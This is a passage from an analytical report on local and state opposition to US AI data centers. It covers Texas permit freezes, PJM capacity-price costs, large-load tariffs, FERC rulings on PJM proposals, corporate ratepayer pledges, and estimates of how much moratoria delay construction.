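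The order also didn't apply to projects with their own power supply or to places outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso, according to TechSpot. Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, called the order a moratorium on grid connections and predicted that it would push developers toward private power plants. Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, dismissed the order as "all hat and no cattle", meaning all talk and no substance.

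Abbott's second order closed much of that gap. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that on September 21 he told the state environmental agency to issue no permits to data center projects until ERCOT and the state's water planning board finished their audits. The agency handles stormwater permits for construction sites and air pollution permits, which a gas plant needs whether or not it connects to the grid.

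In October, the advocacy groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance found that the agency's automated filing system was still approving some data center construction permits. The agency suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and went back to paper applications.

Abbott lifted the moratorium on November 13, ten days after Democrat Gina Hinojosa beat him in the election. She had predicted that he would lift it the day after the vote. His office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts. This fell short of his own order, because ERCOT had collected answers from 433 of the 465 projects but had not published its findings. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) notes that community impacts were only one of the subjects he had asked officials to examine.

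One of the first approvals was an air permit for a 35-turbine gas plant of about 750 MW, which will supply a $24 billion data center that SpaceX plans in the Rio Grande Valley. Abbott lifted the pause on environmental permits, although Mesa's headline says he lifted the data center pause. ERCOT still had to report on the audit, and regulators plan to discuss it on December 17.

Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and has promised to pause new approvals until the legislature passes protections. She wants to ban nondisclosure agreements, give communities a say over sites and make developers show that households won't pay more for power or water. She can replace Abbott's orders on her first day and choose who chairs the utility commission and the environmental agency, but new laws will take longer because bills passed in the spring generally wouldn't take effect until September.

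Repealing the tax exemption may be the easiest part of Hinojosa's program. Mesa reports that 23 of the state's 31 senators support a repeal bill, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee. Hinojosa has reassured businesses since her victory, telling CNN, "It is not that I hate data centers."

### Federal bills and permits

The bill that got furthest in Congress dealt with who pays for data centers' power and did not address where companies build them. It would have required state utility regulators to consider whether data centers and other large users should bear the extra cost of the infrastructure they need, according to KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*. Regulators could still have decided not to charge these users the extra cost.

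The House passed the bill by a wide margin in mid-September 2026. Husted, the Ohio Republican, then tried to pass it quickly in the Senate, as Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) describes. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked it, saying it was too weak, and offered an alternative. On September 30, the bill got 57 of the 60 votes it needed to advance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026). Democrats again objected that it didn't go far enough.

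Husted could tell Ohio voters that he had tried to keep their bills down, and Democrats had little reason to give him that victory five weeks before the election. Their objection was also correct, because a requirement to consider a policy doesn't guarantee that anyone's bill will fall.

A national pause has much less support in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 that would stop construction of new AI data centers until Congress adopts safeguards. A construction ban is very unlikely to pass soon, since 57 senators were willing to advance only a duty to consider costs.

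To speed up construction, President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to simplify environmental reviews for large data centers and to offer federal land for them. The order generally covers data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand or cost at least $500 million. It helps projects that need a federal permit or would use federal land, but most disputes in PJM are over local zoning of private land, which the order doesn't change.

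Trump has so far left that local power mostly alone. In December 2025, he asked his advisers to draft a law overriding many state rules on AI, but told them it should not override state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. After the midterms, he said he would work with states that want data centers, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026). The Data Center Coalition said its members would keep building.

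### Who should decide?

Defenders of a community's right to refuse data centers argue that the people who live beside one should decide whether to have it. Noise, lost farmland and exhaust from gas turbines mostly affect the area around the site, which gains few permanent jobs, while customers everywhere use the computers. Because developers often negotiate in secret, the zoning vote may also be the first time anyone has to answer residents' questions.

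Communities that can reject a data center can also bargain with its developer, and West Virginia's counties have lost that leverage. Voters in Perry, Ohio, for example, want developers to guarantee their revenue promises before they get tax breaks, and a developer has more reason to agree if the village can reject the project.

The argument against local restrictions is that the country needs data centers somewhere, but every county has a reason to prefer somewhere else. Technology companies say that blocking data centers means fewer jobs and lets China gain ground in AI. The spread of restrictions, often to counties with no recorded project, gives the case against them some weight. A county can reasonably decide that it doesn't want a data center, but if thousands do the same, developers may run short of sites with good access to power lines and fiber-optic cables. National value is a weaker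 argument for any particular site, since a data center refused in one county can often be just as useful in another.

Refusals may also push projects toward places with fewer lawyers, reporters and organized residents. Miklian's findings on local news make this plausible, because residents of counties with few news outlets are less likely to learn of a project early enough to object. But that doesn't prove developers choose those counties because others refused them. Taking away the power to refuse wouldn't protect those counties either. Statewide limits on noise and secrecy would help them more, because a county would benefit even if its residents weren't well organized.

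Neither side's principle fits power costs very well. If the people who bear a project's costs should decide whether it gets built, then Loudoun County shouldn't be able to approve data centers that raise the capacity price in New Jersey. Power costs need a state or regional answer, but there is a good case for leaving noise and land use to local officials.

A statewide moratorium can also override local wishes, by stopping a town from hosting a data center it wants. Someone who believes in local control should find that as troubling as a state forcing a data center on an unwilling town. Mills vetoed Maine's bill for the sake of a town that wanted a data center, and Blakeman made a similar argument in New York.

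In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress set a compromise for cell towers, another unpopular kind of infrastructure. Local governments decide where the towers go, but they can't effectively prohibit wireless service. They must also rule on applications within a reasonable time and support any refusal with written evidence. A similar law for data centers would leave counties far more power than West Virginia's law does, but it would probably override the citywide bans that Ohio voters approved in November.

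## Can data centers be made to pay their own way?

Regulators can make a data center pay for the wires that serve it, and Ohio and Virginia have adopted rules to do so. It is much harder to make data centers cover the increase they cause in the capacity price, which customers in all 13 PJM states pay. In the summer of 2026, PJM made two proposals that would have shifted some of that cost, but federal regulators rejected most of one and suspended the other. There is also little evidence that residents would drop their objections if data centers paid in full.

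### Three costs and three remedies

A new data center needs a substation and often a new line to connect it to the grid. Utilities generally charge the developer for equipment that serves nobody else. Other customers are mainly at risk if the utility builds for a very large customer that then closes or never uses as much power as it said it would.

High-voltage lines that serve many customers are a bigger problem. PJM spreads half the cost of its largest new lines over the whole region according to demand, and charges the other half to the areas that use the line most. Customers within each area then share that area's bill. A data center pays its share, but households can still pay for part of a line that nobody would have built without data centers.

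When more demand raises the capacity auction price, everyone who buys capacity pays more. The increase isn't a charge for any particular piece of equipment, so a utility can't simply bill the data center for it.

| Cost | What can make data centers pay | What the remedy leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wires for one customer | Upfront charges and a large-load tariff with minimum payments | Little, if the contract is long enough and the customer stays solvent |
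| Shared transmission | Federal rules on dividing costs between areas, and state rules on dividing them between customers | Lines that serve data centers and other customers at the same time |
| Higher capacity price | New power plants supplied by the data center, or an agreement to go without power in a shortage | Increases from auctions that PJM has already held |

Shared transmission has received the least attention of the three. In June 2026, FERC ordered PJM to justify or change its rules for large loads, but consumer advocates from five states objected that the order didn't address who pays for upgrades to the wider network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). Jacobs points out that no single politician or agency, state or federal, has the authority to keep all data center costs out of household bills.

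### What a large-load tariff does

A large-load tariff is a set of terms that a utility applies only to very big customers. AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus and other parts of the state, has one of the best known. Ohio's utility commission approved the tariff in July 2025 for new data centers larger than 25 MW.

A data center covered by the tariff must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves on AEP Ohio's system, even if it uses less. If it reserves 100 MW and uses only 40 MW, it pays for 85 MW. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including a four-year period in which the data center can build up to its full demand. The owner must show that it can afford these payments, and must pay an exit fee if it cancels the project or can't meet its obligations.

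Those terms protect other customers from paying for unused wires. They don't cover the cost of generating power, because AEP Ohio doesn't own power plants and its customers get their electricity from the market.

Virginia's tariff goes further because Dominion does own plants. In November 2025, state regulators created a rate class for customers of 25 MW or more that use power heavily around the clock. These customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60% of the generation capacity. If Dominion builds a plant for a data center that never reaches its planned size, the data center will still cover much of the cost.

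In the same case, regulators let Dominion raise its base rates, which added about $11 a month to a typical household's bill in 2026. The new rate class will limit future risks to households, but it did not prevent this increase.

Dominion's new terms don't start until January 2027, so the only evidence of what happens after such terms take effect comes from AEP Ohio. The utility stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio in 2023, when it faced more than 30 GW of requests. After its tariff took effect, requests fell to about 13 GW.

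Many of the missing requests were probably speculative. A developer considering five sites can ask for power at all of them if asking costs little, but is unlikely to sign five contracts with minimum payments. Some of the 17 GW may also have been real projects that moved to another utility. If they moved within PJM, Ohio's customers avoided one risk, but regional demand stayed the same. The remaining 13 GW was still almost twice PJM's shortfall of 6.831 GW in its July 2026 auction.

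Data center companies have sometimes resisted such terms. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft backed a competing proposal in the Ohio case, and Jacobs reports that Microsoft argued in Illinois against having to sign binding commitments to cover the costs it causes.

### Why paying the bill doesn't undo the price increase

A data center can pay every charge on its own electricity bill and still raise everyone else's bills. Suppose one draws 1,000 MW at the regional peak. At the July 2026 auction price of $325 per megawatt-day, its capacity would cost about $110 million a year. But PJM bought 138,318 MW in that auction, so each extra dollar per megawatt-day costs customers about $50 million a year. If the data center raised the price by $3, customers as a whole would pay about $150 million more a year, which is more than the data center's own capacity bill.

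New data center demand can't raise PJM's capacity price while the price is at its temporary cap, so it adds to the shortage instead. It could raise the price again once the cap ends or supply recovers. Requiring data centers to make a minimum payment doesn't prevent this, because their demand still counts in the capacity auction.

A tariff can help indirectly, though. If minimum payments discourage speculative requests, the utility may report less future demand to PJM, and PJM may buy less capacity. The effect depends on how many of those requests were in PJM's forecast. The 17 GW drop in AEP Ohio's requests almost certainly doesn't lower the forecast by the same amount.

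The market monitor wants large data centers to bring their own new generation. If a data center's demand and an equivalent amount of new supply arrive together, the balance in the auction hardly changes. The power plant has to be new, because a data center that buys the output of an existing nuclear plant leaves less power for everyone else.

The new generating capacity also has to be somewhat larger than the data center's peak demand. Under the rules for 2028/29, each megawatt of peak demand requires about 0.94 MW of discounted capacity, and PJM counts its benchmark type of plant at 79% of its rated capacity. A 1,000 MW data center would therefore need about 1,200 MW of such plants. Finding gas turbines and a grid connection for them could take years, so the requirement seriously constrains construction as well as dividing costs.

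The monitor asked FERC to confirm that PJM could make large customers wait until the grid had enough capacity and transmission to serve them reliably. FERC refused on March 23, 2026, because the monitor hadn't proved that PJM's rules were unlawful. FERC found that PJM has to identify shortages but doesn't have to solve them, according to RTO Insider. It said its rejection was "unrelated to the gravity of the issues the deficient complaint raises", and it didn't decide whether the monitor's proposed remedy would be a good one.

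### PJM's plan to cut new data centers off first

PJM proposed an "interim resource adequacy service" that would connect data centers sooner but cut their power in a shortage. On June 30, 2026, PJM's member companies rejected the staff's proposals and backed one from an industry group for the largest data center companies, according to *PJM divided over data center response ahead of key actions* (Aton, 2026). PJM's board still went ahead with its own version.

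Chilsen (2026), of the Citizens Utility Board, describes how the plan would have worked:

1. PJM would create a registry of large loads, with information from the local utilities. States and utilities could use it to decide which customers should pay for new capacity and which to cut first.
2. A new customer of 50 MW or more could contract for its own capacity, or keep power in reserve for emergencies.
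3. From June 2027, customers that did neither would lose some or all of their power when the grid was under stress, such as in a heat wave. PJM would cut them before it took other pre-emergency measures.
4. PJM would leave those customers' demand out of the capacity auction, since it wouldn't need to buy capacity for customers it planned to cut.

The fourth step is the one that could have lowered household bills. PJM's board had at first wanted to keep these data centers in the auction, which would have made everyone pay for capacity to serve customers that PJM was going to disconnect anyway. Data centers beyond those already operating accounted for 16,436 MW of the forecast for 2028/29, more than twice the shortfall. Removing them could have lowered demand in later auctions, though not in those PJM had already held.

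PJM also kept open the option of compensating data centers when it cut their power, and let the states decide which customers would pay. Households could therefore have ended up paying data centers to switch off. PJM pointed out that data centers could waive the compensation, and that companies that had signed a White House pledge to protect other customers had to waive it.

#### Would data centers really switch off?

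The plan saves money only if PJM can count on data centers to cut their power use during shortages. If PJM buys no capacity for a data center and that data center keeps drawing power through a shortage, other customers face a greater risk of blackouts.

The market monitor doubts, with good reason, that data centers will reduce their demand when the grid needs them to. An idle AI data center wastes very expensive chips, and its owner may have promised customers constant service. Backup generators can keep the computers running without the grid, but air pollution permits often limit how long the generators can operate. A shortage during a winter storm can also last for days, which is much harder to handle than a few hot afternoons.

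The industry replies that some computing can wait, and that flexibility should be voluntary. Training an AI model can usually be paused and resumed, but chatbot users expect immediate answers. In 2025, Google agreed to reduce machine-learning work at times of high electricity demand under a contract with Indiana Michigan Power, a utility in PJM. The Data Center Coalition, the industry group, had objected to an earlier version of PJM's plan as discriminatory.

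Both sides may be right about different data centers. One company's agreement to reduce certain work shows that cuts are technically possible, but not that dozens of data centers would all cut their demand in the same storm. To rely on such cuts, PJM would need automatic controls or penalties greater than the value of the computing.

#### FERC's ruling of October 9

According to Howland, concerns about state authority and possible discrimination led FERC to reject both the interim service and PJM's rules for customers that bring their own new capacity. Breslin (2026) reports in *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* that PJM can still change how it tracks and manages huge new customers.

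Tracking could be useful even without the cuts. The day before the ruling, Howland reported in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026) that the federal Energy Department had urged PJM to track which projects open and which are delayed, reduced or cancelled. The department argued that this could help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for it. Tracking would also help PJM avoid counting data centers that will never open.

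SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) says the decision leaves the cuts largely to the states. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires new customers of 75 MW or more to reduce their demand in grid emergencies. But most of Texas is on its own grid, while PJM covers 13 states and Washington, D.C. If New Jersey makes its data centers switch off and Virginia doesn't, New Jersey faces the political opposition to the rule while customers in Virginia share the benefit.

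The November elections may make states more willing to try to make data centers pay their own way. Allsup (2026), in *What the midterms mean for data center developers in PJM*, notes that the region's incoming leaders campaigned on affordable energy and limits on data centers, and will help write the rules for cutting power to these facilities.

#### An option for data centers next to power plants

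FERC has accepted a similar idea for data centers that share a site with a power plant. In December 2025, it ordered PJM to offer them several kinds of service, including one that lets a data center draw power from the grid only when the lines have room and there is no emergency. A data center using this service pays no charge for generation capacity because PJM doesn't have to plan for its demand, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

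The data center also needs its own meter and equipment that limits how much power it can draw, which makes its promise to use less more credible than a contract alone would. The service could keep new demand out of the capacity auction, but it is an option only for certain sites, and a company that wants reliable grid power can choose a different service.

Troutman Energy Report (2026), a law firm's publication, describes a further option, in which data centers that want full service but are waiting for new lines can connect sooner if they accept interruptions until the lines are ready. PJM was still revising the details in mid-2026, after FERC had accepted some of its proposed rules and rejected others.

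### The backstop auction

PJM's other proposal was to buy new power plants directly, in a one-time auction separate from the normal capacity market. It filed this plan with FERC on July 31, 2026, about ten days after the shortfall became public. The governors of PJM states and the White House had asked for this kind of action (American Public Power Association).

PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) sets out the design:

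1. PJM would start with the 6,831 MW shortfall from the July auction and subtract new supply that utilities or data centers had already arranged.
2. Owners of new plants would offer capacity at a price of their choosing. The plants would have to open by June 2032. Customers who agreed to cut their use could also take part.
3. PJM would choose the offers that could start earliest, and the cheapest among those. The average price could not exceed $555 per megawatt-day.
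4. The winners would get up to 15 years of guaranteed payments, ending in 2043. They would sell their capacity in the regular auctions, and customers would make up the difference if the auction price was lower than their offer.
5. PJM would divide the cost among areas according to how much each expected its large loads and other demand to grow between 2026 and 2028.

Guaranteed payments address one reason companies haven't built more plants: developers can't easily borrow money for a plant that will run for decades when the capacity price is known only two years ahead. Alongside the auction, PJM set out to match data centers with developers who could build plants under private contracts. Customers wouldn't have to guarantee the payments under those contracts.

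The extra cost to customers depends on the regular capacity price. If PJM bought the full 6,831 MW at $555 per megawatt-day while the regular price stayed at $325, customers would pay the $230 difference, or about $570 million a year. That is about 3.5% of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July auction. If everyone in PJM shared it equally, a household with 2 kW of peak demand would pay about 70 cents more a month. New plants could eventually lower the regular price, because their owners would have to offer the capacity in the regular auction at zero.

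The risk to any one area could be much larger. Each area's share of the cost would stay the same for all 15 years, even if the data centers PJM expected there never opened. PJM wanted utilities to pass the cost on to the data centers responsible. If the utilities didn't, PJM would charge every customer in the area, including households. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM said the plan's success depended on states protecting their customers from such cost shifts.

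Maryland's consumer advocate objected for this reason, warning that the plan could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs, according to Azhar (2026), in *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*. That would average about $37 million a year over 15 years. Even this worst case is small next to what customers already pay for capacity, but it would commit them to paying for years for demand that might not appear.

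On September 29, FERC accepted the plan but suspended it for five months and ordered further review of who pays, how much collateral electricity suppliers must provide, and what happens if a utility leaves PJM. The collateral was a substantial burden on suppliers, at $1.5 million for each megawatt they were responsible for. Troutman Energy Report says FERC encouraged PJM to avoid the review by filing a better proposal.

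PJM had planned to start taking offers the next day, but it postponed the auction, and FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

By early November, PJM had revised the plan and needed to buy much less. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the auction could be for as little as 630 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At that size and the same prices as before, the extra cost would be about $53 million a year instead of $570 million.

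The new forecasts strengthen the monitor's complaint about unbuilt data centers, although forecasts that fell this quickly could rise again. If the new forecasts are right, a large part of the shortage in the July auction came from demand that won't arrive by 2028. Customers will still pay that auction's price in 2028/29 because PJM has already bought the capacity.

A one-time purchase would be too small if data centers grow as PJM expects. PJM has projected a shortage of 50 to 60 GW over the next decade, about eight times the original target for the backstop auction. PJM's November proposal to review new power plants and large customers jointly could connect new supply and demand to the grid together, but it doesn't determine who pays. Howland reports that some other grid operators made proposals at the same time on flexible demand, customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information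 on costs.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

While regulators argued over rules, the White House asked technology companies to make voluntary commitments. In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to build, bring or buy the new power supply their data centers need and to pay for the upgrades required to deliver it. They agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for power set aside for them whether or not they use it. The pledge also covers local jobs and the use of backup generators to help the grid in an emergency.

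Companies that kept all of these promises would cover much of what PJM and the monitor want them to. New supply would limit the effect on the capacity price, and payment for unused power would serve the same purpose as a minimum charge. But the pledge is voluntary and has no penalty for companies that break it. It also doesn't bind developers that haven't signed, including many of the firms that build data centers and rent them to technology companies.

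It is hard even to tell whether a company has kept its promise. For example, a company could pay for a new solar farm that produces as much electricity in a year as its data center uses, while PJM counts the farm for very little capacity on a winter morning. The company could say it had paid for its power even if other customers still faced a higher capacity price.

Jacobs considers such promises inadequate and wants regulators to make companies keep them. A pledge could still help, because a utility commission that wants minimum payments can remind a company that it has already publicly agreed to them, much as PJM did over compensation for power cuts.

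Some companies have made their own promises to communities:

- Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. It also promised not to seek local property tax breaks and to replace more water than it uses.
- OpenAI promised the same month that its Stargate data centers would pay their own way on energy, with a separate plan for each community.
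- Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers. Where new power supply wasn't yet available, it would estimate how much its demand had raised prices and cover that too.

Anthropic's promise is the most relevant to PJM because it includes the effect on prices, but it is also the hardest to check. The monitor can estimate how much all data centers together add to the cost of an auction, but the result for one company depends on which other data centers are already in the calculation. When an auction clears at the price cap, a company could conclude that its data center had no effect on the price.

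There is little public evidence that companies have kept these promises. Contracts such as Google's show that some will accept limits on their power use. Microsoft's position in Illinois is contrary evidence, although that case began in 2025 and the company may have taken its position before it made its promises in January. A signed contract that regulators can enforce is better evidence of who will pay than a pledge or a general statement of principles.

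### Would residents object less if data centers paid?

Very little research directly tests whether people would be more likely to support a local data center if the company covered every cost to other electricity customers. A direct test would describe the same data center to two groups and tell only one of them that the company would cover those costs. Published polls have mostly measured whether higher bills would reduce support instead.

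Politico found that even a $10 rise in monthly bills halved support, which suggests that a guarantee against higher bills could keep some supporters from changing their minds. The finding doesn't show that the guarantee would win over people who already object to the noise or the loss of farmland.

Making data centers pay their own way would probably have a limited effect on opposition, since most people in Gallup's poll who weren't worried about energy still opposed a local data center. But opposition fell in the AI Policy Institute's poll when the question added AI safety rules. People may respond to almost any sign that someone is holding the companies accountable, so a rule on bills could have a similar effect.

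Ohio approved AEP Ohio's tariff more than a year before the November 2026 election, yet opponents of data centers won every local ballot question in the state. The tariff clearly didn't end the backlash, but this is only a rough test of its effect. AEP Ohio serves only part of the state, many voters had probably never heard of the tariff, and it did nothing about the capacity price. Opposition might also have been stronger without it.

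There is no clear case in PJM of a board or a town's voters changing their decision because a developer offered better terms on power bills. Perry, Ohio, comes closest to showing that terms matter, since its voters asked for guarantees instead of a ban. Those guarantees concerned noise and local tax revenue, which a village can negotiate with a developer, unlike the regional price of capacity.

Residents may find even a generous offer on bills hard to believe. While the price cap lasts, removing every data center from the auction would save the 2 kW household only about $7.40 a month, and other changes in the bill could easily hide that saving. Residents also have little reason to trust the promises of a developer that has kept its plans secret for a year. An independent regulator could make the offer more credible by publishing what each data center pays and what it costs other customers.

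## Is the backlash changing where and how fast AI data centers are built?

Local opposition has so far done little to slow AI data center construction nationally. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in October 2026 that moratoria would probably delay about 2.3 GW of US projects, while 38 GW was due to open in 2027. The effect could be much larger from 2028, because most projects planned for that year haven't started construction and several states that expected to host them have elected governors who want a pause. For now, shortages of power and equipment hold up more projects than local opposition does. Many developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building a gas plant on site, which can raise new objections from neighbors.

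### When a refusal reduces computing power

A developer that meets resistance can cancel a project, delay it, move it or build it on more expensive terms. Moving a project does not reduce total computing power. Cancellations and delays reduce it only if no other site takes over, and more expensive terms reduce it only if they lead the company to build less. Suppose a company has ordered 100 MW of chips and a county rejects the building meant for them. If the company has space elsewhere by the time the chips arrive, it will run as many as it would have otherwise.

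Large companies often have another site available. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026) describes holding land in several places as standard practice. It reports that developers increasingly withdraw a proposal before the vote, so that opponents in other counties can't cite a public rejection, and then apply somewhere friendlier or change the design. It doesn't count how often this happens. Miklian points out that following a company's later proposals would show who faces the next development, but his study doesn't do that. Without that tracking, counts of cancelled projects may include some that are going ahead under another name in a neighboring county.

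A data center project's move out of PJM matters more to PJM's customers than to AI companies. If a project moves from Ohio to Texas, the world's computing power stays the same, but PJM's capacity auction no longer includes the project's demand, just as if it had been canceled. A move within PJM keeps that demand in the auction, so it doesn't help PJM's customers.

### How much is operating and under construction?

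Counts of US data centers differ, but their electricity use gives a rough idea of how much is operating. The IEA estimated that they used about 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 21 GW. PJM's forecast for 2028/29 included about 5 GW from data centers already running, so PJM probably has between a fifth and a quarter of the national total. This share is approximate because the two figures cover different years and PJM's is for peak demand.

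In January 2026, PJM forecast that the region's summer peak would grow from about 156 GW to about 222 GW by 2036. Howland reports a PJM estimate that data center demand alone could grow by 70 GW by 2038, which is 14 times what the region's existing data centers use. Utilities have since lowered their near-term forecasts for large loads, so PJM's next forecast may be lower too.

SemiAnalysis, which tracks individual sites through permit filings and satellite images, has the most detailed construction figures. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) count 33.8 GW of data center capacity due in 2027 in their top 20 states and say about three-quarters of it is already under construction. They expect another 62.2 GW nationally in 2028.

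Other forecasters are much more cautious. The research firm Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of data center capacity that came online in 2025 and 5 GW under construction for 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Knuhtsen and his co-authors reply that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves, and that Sightline probably tracks mainly large, publicly announced projects.

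Forecasts of global data center growth also differ. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts more than 50 GW of new capacity in 2027, about as much as existed at the end of 2024. The investor Brad Gerstner guessed 25 GW. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) forecasts more than 100 GW over five years, which could average as little as 20 GW a year.

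SemiAnalysis sells its data to investors, so it has a reason to defend its numbers. But it has also published images of 40 campuses, totaling more than 24 GW, that it says are in an advanced stage of construction for 2027. If most of them open on time, Gerstner's guess is too low.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to *Data Insights* from the research group Epoch AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Newer chips do more computing per megawatt, so a company short of sites can still add computing power by replacing the chips in its existing buildings.

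### Setting the blocked projects against the total

SemiAnalysis checked individual projects and found about 21 GW in areas with moratoria. It expected delays at only three, totaling about 2.3 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The other projects avoid delay because the restriction covers a different site or permit, or will expire before they need the approval it blocks.

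If nothing replaced the 2.3 GW, and all of it was due in 2027, the United States would add 6% less capacity that year. If new computing power doubles every nine months, as Epoch AI estimates, losing 6% of it would set growth back by about 0.8 months, or a little over three weeks (9 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.94) months).

The table applies the same calculation to two larger estimates of how much is at risk in 2028. One comes from analysts at the bank UBS, cited in Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The other, by Barkin and her co-authors, covers the capacity planned in states where a candidate for governor wanted a pause.

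| Case | US capacity affected | Share of that year's additions | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that moratoria will probably delay | 2.3 GW of 38 GW in 2027 | 6% | Less than 1 month |
| UBS estimate of capacity at risk from pauses | Not given in GW | About 30% of 2028 | About 4.6 months |
| Every state with a pause candidate in the 2026 election | 30 GW of 62.2 GW in 2028 | 48% | About 8.5 months |

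The last two rows are closer to upper limits than to forecasts, because they assume that every exposed project misses all of 2028 and that companies find no other site for any of them. Barkin and her co-authors say the actual delay depends on which permits each project still needs and how long a pause lasts.

The figure in the first row could easily be too low because it leaves out Texas's freeze on environmental permits and the rezonings that local boards refused outright. The Digital Gateway in Virginia would have needed 3 to 6 GW, more than the three delayed projects combined, although SemiAnalysis considers such early-stage plans too speculative to count. If total construction in 2027 is only half what SemiAnalysis expects, the share doubles to 12% and the delay to almost two months.

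The doubling time is uncertain too. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further, though the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only be a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If doubling now takes a year, each delay in the table becomes a third longer. Epoch AI also counts chips sold worldwide, including those that don't yet have a data center to go in, so the conversion is rough at best. Still, delaying AI computing by just half a year would have required the moratoria in force in October 2026 to stop several times as much capacity as SemiAnalysis estimated.

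### What else holds projects up

Technology executives have tended to blame a shortage of power. On Amazon's earnings call in July 2025, chief executive Andy Jassy called power the biggest constraint, ahead of chips. That November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company could end up with chips in storage because it had nowhere to plug them in. In August 2026, *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reported that power and other constraints were delaying more projects than moratoria were.

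In several metropolitan areas, a new grid connection now takes seven to ten years, according to Knuhtsen and his co-authors. Equipment is also scarce. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold their main electrical products three to four years ahead, and delivery of one part used in large transformers can take three to five years. Buyers pay deposits to hold their place in line, which favors companies with plenty of cash. Hitachi Energy is building another factory in South Boston, Virginia, but it won't open until 2028.

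Data center projects in PJM's territory can fall behind schedule even without local opposition. The developer DataOne is building a 300 MW campus in New Jersey for the computing company Nebius and planned to have 100 MW running by the end of 2025, but had about 25 MW by mid-December. SemiAnalysis attributes the delay to late deliveries and to electrical and cooling work that took longer than DataOne expected. Builders elsewhere complain that workers don't show up, and some pay high wages and provide housing to attract them.

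Chips may soon be scarcer than data center buildings. Eliahou Ontiveros and his co-authors think memory and processors could become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. If they are right, blocking a data center would do AI companies very little harm, because they would have more sites than chips to fill them. SemiAnalysis forecasts a high number of buildings and estimates that moratoria will do little harm, both of which point toward a chip shortage.

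Money is the hardest limit to judge. The largest cloud companies will spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, up from about $437 billion in 2025, according to Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout*. In June, Epoch AI calculated that spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarizes its August analysis of Anthropic's plans, which concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading AI companies. Interest rates rose late that summer and AI shares then fell sharply, so that conclusion may already be too optimistic, especially for smaller companies.

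In an October 2025 securities filing, Microsoft listed community opposition and local moratoria among the risks that could delay its data centers. Companies list almost anything that might later prompt a shareholder lawsuit, so the filing doesn't show how much delay Microsoft expected.

### On-site gas plants and the people next to them

These limits are hard to separate from opposition, because getting around one can expose a project to more of it. A developer facing a seven-year wait to connect to the grid may build its own gas plant. The plant needs an air permit and probably a pipeline, and opponents can fight both.

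Project Jupiter, a campus that the developer STACK is building for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is the best-documented example. In November 2025, the project's backers applied to run two separate gas plants on the campus. They promised that each plant would emit slightly less than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which much stricter federal rules apply. State regulators found that one plant could emit as much as 521 tons and the other 388. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, the regulators ordered a hearing and postponed their decision by three months.

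Oracle withdrew the turbines in April and proposed fuel cells, which it expects to emit about 37 tons a year. But fuel cells need gas too, and the State Land Office wouldn't let the pipeline cross state land. Staff at FERC, which also regulates gas pipelines, objected that the state's historic preservation office hadn't approved the route. SemiAnalysis now expects the campus to get its first power in 2029, although Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027.

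Residents were partly responsible for both the cleaner design and the delay, though the pipeline would have needed its approvals even if nobody had objected to the data center. Knuhtsen and his co-authors conclude that opposition rarely stops a well-funded project of this size but can add months at each step, and in this case several steps came one after another.

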